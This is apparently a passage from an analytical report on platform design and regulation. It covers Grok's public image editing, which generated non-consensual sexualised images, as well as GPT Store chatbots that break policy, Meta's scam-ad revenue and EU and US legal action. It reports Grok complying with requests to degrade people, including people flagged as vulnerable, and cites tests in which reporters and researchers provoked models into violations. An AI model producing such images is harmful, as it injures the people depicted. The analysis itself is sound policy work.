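In May, Paris prosecutors passed a wider case against X, over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued X Corp. and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, according to Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Wired article.

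### A permissive model, weak enforcement or a harmful feature?

All three contributed, but the evidence is clearest for the permissive model. The Reuters reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which declined every one, so the technology to refuse existed. Before 31 of Grok's 45 responses in the first round, the reporters had warned that the person in the photograph was particularly vulnerable, and before 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade that person. Grok therefore had the information it needed to refuse, unlike in the case of the phishing email, where the harmful part never reaches the model.

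Enforcement also appears to have been weak. Vergnolle cites press reports of internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none within three weeks. When the researchers reported images for breach of copyright instead, X removed them quickly.

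Repeat offenders produced much of the abuse that Fontana and colleagues found. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for 20.3%. If X had suspended every user after a first case, it would have prevented 687 of the cases (1,526 − 839), or 45%, provided that nobody opened a new account. The true share might be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests. But suspension would not have protected the people in the other 839 images. Legal action against individuals has the same limit, because it begins after the image exists. In July, xAI sued a user over illegal content made with Grok, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

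The feature mainly affects the scale of the abuse and its effect on victims. A permissive model in a private app can produce the same picture, but the user must supply the photograph and find an audience. On X, the image appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers could see it. Other users could see that the request had worked and copy it. The image-editing feature was already available when Musk posted his picture, so publicity probably caused much of the fourteenfold increase. Each public reply added to that publicity.

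Nobody has counted the images that people made privately, so it is harder to say how much abuse the feature caused compared with a private chatbot. The number of public images fell sharply while the private chatbot still complied with most of the reporters' requests. This shows that the same model can behave differently in two parts of a service, but X had also placed stricter rules on the public one.

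### What would each remedy have changed?

The four remedies below act at different points, and only a stricter refusal prevents the image on every surface.

| Remedy | Public replies on X | Grok's app and website |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter refusal by the model | Prevents most of the images | Prevents most of the images |
| Consent requirement | Protects people whose photos Grok can link to an account | Protects few people, because users upload the photos themselves |
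| No public reply | Grok still makes the image, but the user has to post it | No effect |
| Payment barrier | Reduces the number of users, including harmless ones | No effect unless the company adds one there too |

#### A stricter refusal

If Grok had refused as reliably as its rivals did in the Reuters test, few of the images would have existed. However, even a small failure rate matters when a feature is this popular. If users had asked for the same 1.8 million sexualised images and Grok had refused 99% of the requests, it would still have published 18,000 in nine days. The real number would probably have been lower, because many people would have given up after seeing others refused.

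Refusals would also have to cover gradual changes. Fontana and colleagues found that users often asked for a series of small edits, such as opening a shirt, changing the fabric or altering a pose. Only 42.2% of the abusive conversations involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. Some users asked Grok to combine a picture of a person with a picture of a costume. A filter that looks for sexual words would miss many of these requests, so Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the result, before Grok posts anything.

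A model that refused all such edits would also turn away people editing photographs of themselves. A customer might want to see how a swimsuit would look on her before buying it, for example. However, only 57 of the 1,526 requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the photograph.

#### A consent requirement

A model can't determine whether the person in a photograph has consented to an edit, but X has a record of which account posted it. X could let Grok edit a picture only when that account requests it, or ask the account holder to approve other people's requests. Either change would prevent a stranger from using Grok to undress a woman in a photo she posted by replying to her post.

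A determined user could save the picture and upload it from his own account. The account holder also isn't always the person in the photograph. A newspaper could approve edits to a picture it posted of a politician, and a man could do the same with a picture of his former girlfriend. Checking the identity of everyone in a photograph would close these gaps, but X would have to collect a lot of information about people's faces. Requiring approval would also block harmless jokes, such as putting a party hat on a footballer, unless the rule applied only to sexual edits, in which case X would again need software to recognise them.

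#### No public reply

X could have made Grok send edited images only to the person who asked for them. Users could still have posted the images, but they would have had to do it separately and under their own names, which would have discouraged some and made others easier to punish. Sending the images privately would also have kept Grok's replies from advertising the feature.

The image would still exist, though, and the victim might never learn about it. Private delivery would also make abuse harder for outsiders to measure. Fontana and colleagues could study Grok only because its replies were public, as X had declined their request for official data access.

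#### A payment barrier

Charging for image editing reduces casual use and can link an account to a payment card. Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that xAI presented the charge as a way to stop anonymous abuse. But the charge applies equally to harmful and harmless requests, so an abuser who is willing to pay can continue, and the company earns money from the abuse. X extended its restrictions to paying users within a week, which suggests that it didn't consider payment sufficient. All the cases that Fontana and colleagues found date from after the charge was introduced.

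### Is it better to fix the model or the feature?

The Grok case supports the argument that a good refusal works everywhere people use the model, while a company has to repeat a design fix in each place. X restricted Grok's public account but left the app and website unchanged, so people could still get the images there. If xAI had trained the model to refuse, the protection would have applied in all three places and in any product the company later built with it.

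This argument holds only if a refusal in one product carries over to another, which isn't always true. Some models refuse a request in chat but carry it out when they have tools. An image editor may also use a different model from the chatbot that receives the request. A company therefore still has to test each product.

The feature's design also matters after the model is fixed, because the model will still miss some requests it should refuse. In a private chat, only one person gets the resulting image, while in a public thread everyone reading sees it and learns that the request works. For xAI, a stricter model was the more urgent fix because rival companies already had one. Requiring the account holder's approval would then have limited the damage from requests the model failed to catch.

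### Stores of user-made chatbots

Some AI companies let customers write instructions for their own version of a chatbot and publish it in a store. OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. The company has to supervise these chatbots, as Facebook has to supervise the pages and groups its users create.

Estimates of how many chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store break its usage policy vary widely. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 of them in three areas: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. When sent questions designed to provoke a violation, 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke the policy. By contrast, *GPTracker* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) collected about 755,000 chatbots from the store and identified about 2,000, or roughly 0.3%, that people were using for forbidden purposes.

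The first figure measures how many chatbots in three risky areas will break a rule under pressure, while the second measures how many in the whole store appear to serve a forbidden purpose. A store could remove all 2,000 misused chatbots and still have most of the problem that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

Rodriguez and colleagues also put their questions to the standard models behind the chatbots. They concluded that most violations came from these models and that customisation tended to make existing weaknesses worse. This further supports fixing the model first, because one improvement would reach hundreds of thousands of chatbots, more than any team could review by hand. The store is a separate problem because it helps people find a chatbot that someone else has already adapted for a forbidden purpose.

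### Age limits on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, partner or fictional character. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 72% said they had used a companion chatbot at least once.

Companies first tried to make these products safe for children with rules about conversation, such as a ban on sexual content. Such rules work poorly against harm that builds up slowly. A lonely 14-year-old might talk to a character for five hours every night and stop seeing her friends, even though no single message breaks a rule.

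In October 2025, Character.AI announced that from 25 November it would no longer let people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and that it would limit them to two hours a day in the meantime. They could still use other features, such as making videos. In January 2026, Meta said it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters, though they could still use its general assistant. If that assistant agrees to play a character, a teenager can have much the same conversation there, so Meta still relies on the assistant's refusals.

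With an age limit, a company doesn't have to judge each message, but it has to know which users are children. Suppose a service has a million users, 10% of them under 18. Its software identifies 90% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children. The company would miss 10,000 children and require 45,000 adults to prove their age or lose access. The limit would also exclude teenagers who used the product harmlessly, and some of them would move to a service that doesn't check.

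## Why do companies keep designs that weaken their rules, and what can the law require?

Companies often keep these designs because the features that spread harm also bring in users and revenue. Money isn't always the reason, since the same features are useful to honest people and the effects of changing them are hard to predict. European law already requires the largest platforms to reduce risks that arise from their design. In the United States, a jury in 2026 found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young user, and both companies have appealed.

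A platform loses little business by banning a false claim, because posts making that claim are a tiny part of what its users read, but a design change affects all of them. If Facebook made it harder to invite people to its groups, those for choirs and school reunions would grow more slowly along with those for movements like Stop the Steal, and members would have less reason to open the site and see its advertisements. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook executives had known for years that the tools behind the rapid growth of groups made it harder to build healthy communities. The company began overhauling groups after its own research linked them to calls for violence following the 2020 election.

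### Proposals that Facebook weakened or dropped

In 2017 and 2018, Facebook employees designed several changes to make the site less divisive. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) traces what happened to those changes, using internal documents and interviews.

One proposal, called Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of posts disproportionately favoured by hyperactive users. Because of how the news feed counted engagement, a person who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than someone who reacted to 15. The hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average, and some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, and other executives objected to the proposal. Zuckerberg approved it but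 cut its weighting by 80%.

Another team, Common Ground, wanted Facebook to suggest a wider range of groups and to let moderators move heated arguments into temporary subgroups. The team warned in 2018 that its proposals might lower engagement, and called some of them "antigrowth". It later disbanded.

It is less clear that executives opposed these ideas to protect revenue. Political caution explains much of this account at least as well. "Antigrowth" was the team's own warning, not an executive's reason for refusing. People recalled Kaplan asking whether Sparing Sharing would penalise a Girl Scout troop that posted constantly to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example, but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. Executives also feared that some changes would affect conservatives more than liberals, when conservatives were already accusing Facebook of bias.

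Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, replied the next day in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He accused the Journal of relying on "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignoring dozens of other changes, such as reducing clickbait and no longer recommending groups that repeatedly broke Facebook's rules. He wrote that such steps sometimes cost the company revenue, but gave no figures for how much any of them had reduced division.

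One measure on Rosen's list had a disputed effect. In 2018, Facebook changed the news feed to favour posts from friends and family over news. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, blamed this change for his company's trouble reaching people with articles about self-care and animals. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had its own reasons to object.

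### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

Meta's documents about advertising contain more direct evidence that revenue influenced enforcement. Reuters described them in late 2025, in articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that every day its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

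Meta banned advertisers only if its software calculated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for ads. According to a February 2025 document, the team responsible for vetting advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote.

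If the 10% estimate was right, the limit equalled about one dollar in every 67 that Meta earned from prohibited advertisements. The team could probably have removed advertisements worth more than that without exceeding the limit, because Meta sells advertising space by auction and other bidders would have bought some of the freed space.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and tests of the higher charges had reduced scam reports and slightly lowered revenue. Meta also aimed to reduce the share of its revenue that came from prohibited advertisements to 7.3% by the end of 2025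 and 5.8% in 2027. So Meta was trying to reduce scams, but the documents indicate that it weighed how fast to do so against the income it would lose.

The clearest example is Meta's advertising business in China. Meta calculated that 19% of its revenue from Chinese advertisers came from banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. After Zuckerberg intervened, Meta paused the team's work, disbanded it and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But the team had halved the share within months, so Meta can't have lacked the technical means to reduce it.

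Much of the problem is weak enforcement, and some is badly written policy. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The design of the service makes both worse. Meta's software shows people advertisements that match their interests, so someone who clicks on a scam is likely to see more.

### Innocent reasons for caution

A high threshold for bans can also protect honest businesses. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *F* the harm of letting a fraudster continue and *B* the harm of banning an honest advertiser. Banning does less harm overall when

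*pF* > (1 − *p*)*B*

A threshold of 95% is right only if *B* is 19 times *F* (0.95 / 0.05), meaning that one wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business. That might be reasonable if the honest advertiser is a bakery that finds all its customers through Facebook and the fraudsters sell poor copies of handbags. It is much harder to defend if the fraudsters empty people's savings accounts. The victims bear most of *F*, while Meta loses revenue whenever it bans anyone, so Meta's interests favour a higher threshold than the victims would choose.

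Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for Meta's treatment of large customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, but some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A company that runs thousands of advertisements will collect more strikes by mistake, but Meta could allow for that by looking at the proportion of the company's advertisements that break the rules.

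Uncertainty is a better reason for caution about the design of a feed. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed showed people a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, so an executive who refused to introduce one that year would have been right about misinformation, whatever the motive. Free expression is another reason for caution, and the Common Ground team itself decided that Facebook shouldn't police people's opinions.

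Companies can reduce uncertainty by running experiments, but these may leave some users unprotected. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes how TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Uncertainty can justify a short trial, but not one that continues after the results are clear.

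### The European duty to reduce risks from design

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* notes that these risks include disinformation linked to recommendation systems. Regulators don't need to prove why a company kept a design. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

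A platform can therefore break the law even if it removes every forbidden post. In November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, these recommendations can be harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and focused on ones that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. They alleged that the harm came from repetition, so neither better enforcement nor a sensible new rule would have stopped it.

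The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children.

The main DSA actions on design and risk are below.

| Date | Company | Issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading blue checkmarks and poor transparency | €120 million fine |
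| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive features such as infinite scrolling | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Inadequate risk assessment | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | Failure to assess and reduce risks from illegal products | €550 million fine |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetitive recommendations | Preliminary finding |
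| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

The fines show that the Commission will punish poor risk assessment. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that an assessment must address how a service's design may contribute to harm. AliExpress plans to appeal its fine (Oelofse, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*, 2026). The cases that would most directly change social media feeds are unfinished, and the companies are contesting them. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

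The latest case against Meta concerns the same problem as the Reuters documents. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities, which would make fraud harder without requiring software to judge every advertisement. Meta firmly rejected the findings, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

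A large enough fine could change the incentive. Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, according to one internal document, and earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, according to another. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day. At that rate, the maximum DSA fine would be about $14 billion, or 22 days' revenue. But the largest fine so far, against AliExpress, is less than one day of Meta's revenue, and the Commission took more than two and a half years after opening its Meta case to reach a preliminary finding.

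Chapman argues that fines alone won't make platforms safe, and that regulators should set measurable targets and have independent monitors check whether platforms meet them. Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, explains that the Commission doesn't publish the legal records behind its investigations. Officials also keep their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms can't cheat. That is sensible, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests measure harm well.

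### Design as a defective product in the United States

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of that content. People who say a platform has injured them therefore often sue over its design, as they might sue the maker of a car with faulty brakes.

Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash sued Snap, arguing that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 did not block the claim, because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users published.

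Claims about social media addiction are harder to separate from content. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The $6 million verdict also covered Google, which owns YouTube. Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, and so did YouTube (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

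Meta is right that content matters, since people wouldn't scroll for hours through dull videos. But a feed that stopped after 20 videos might do less harm than an endless one showing the same videos. Meta could add such a stopping point without reviewing any posts, so a claim about endless scrolling resembles the Snapchat case. A claim about recommendations is harder to separate from publishing, because choosing what to show people is part of what a publisher does.

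Meta takes in $6 million about every 13 minutes, so even if the verdict survives, the case would change the company's incentives only if many other claimants won too. A verdict about one person also gives engineers little guidance, because it doesn't specify which changes would have made the product safe enough.

### AI duties that go beyond the model

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists training a model to refuse as one of several possible safeguards, along with monitoring what users send and what the model produces, limiting API access to vetted users, and widening access in stages. Companies that sign the chapter must keep gathering evidence about a model's risks after release and report serious incidents.

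The code lets each developer choose safeguards that suit the risk and focuses on severe dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so it may do little about a harmful feature like Grok's public image editing. The DSA can apply to such features when they are part of a large platform, which is why the Commission could investigate Grok on X.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the act doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring accounts or verifying users' identities. The state can penalise a company for breaking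 its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

A separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, regulates the product more directly. An operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. The reminder addresses a harm that builds up over many messages that are each acceptable, but a lonely teenager can easily dismiss it.

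### Would building codes work for platforms?

Broniatowski told GW Today that platforms should have something like building codes. Airports and stadiums serve different purposes, but both need clearly marked exits. Industry, government and community organisations would write the codes together, using scientific evidence. His later proposal with Simons, which also covers AI, adds independent inspectors.

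A building code has an advantage over a lawsuit because a company knows its obligations before anyone gets hurt. The code also applies to competitors, so a company that slows the growth of its groups wouldn't lose users to a rival whose groups grow faster.

The main difficulty is a lack of evidence. Engineers can specify the width of a fire exit because they know how quickly people pass through a door, but nobody yet knows how many groups a page should be able to link to or how many invitations a person should be able to send. Regulators can use the theory that flexible structures weaken moderation to rank platforms roughly, but not to set safe limits. A rule adopted too early could also do harm, as a compulsory chronological feed might have done in 2020.

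The first codes would therefore be more useful if they required tests instead of particular designs. For example, a code could require a platform to test a new invitation tool on a sample of users before launch, measure how much it helped groups with many violations to grow, and show an inspector the results. Limits on mass forwarding are better suited to a fixed rule, because highly forwarded messages became much rarer after WhatsApp tightened its limit.

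Codes could also restrict speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, but left open whether it also protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A limit on forwarding that applies to every message would be easier to defend than a requirement to promote reliable news, though it would slow harmless messages too.

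Testing and inspection would also cost money, and Meta can afford them more easily than a new competitor can. The DSA deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for very large platforms, but a small AI company can release a dangerous feature too. Inspectors would have to check a service much more often than they check a building. An inspection of Grok in autumn 2025, for example, would have missed the image-editing feature that xAI added in December.
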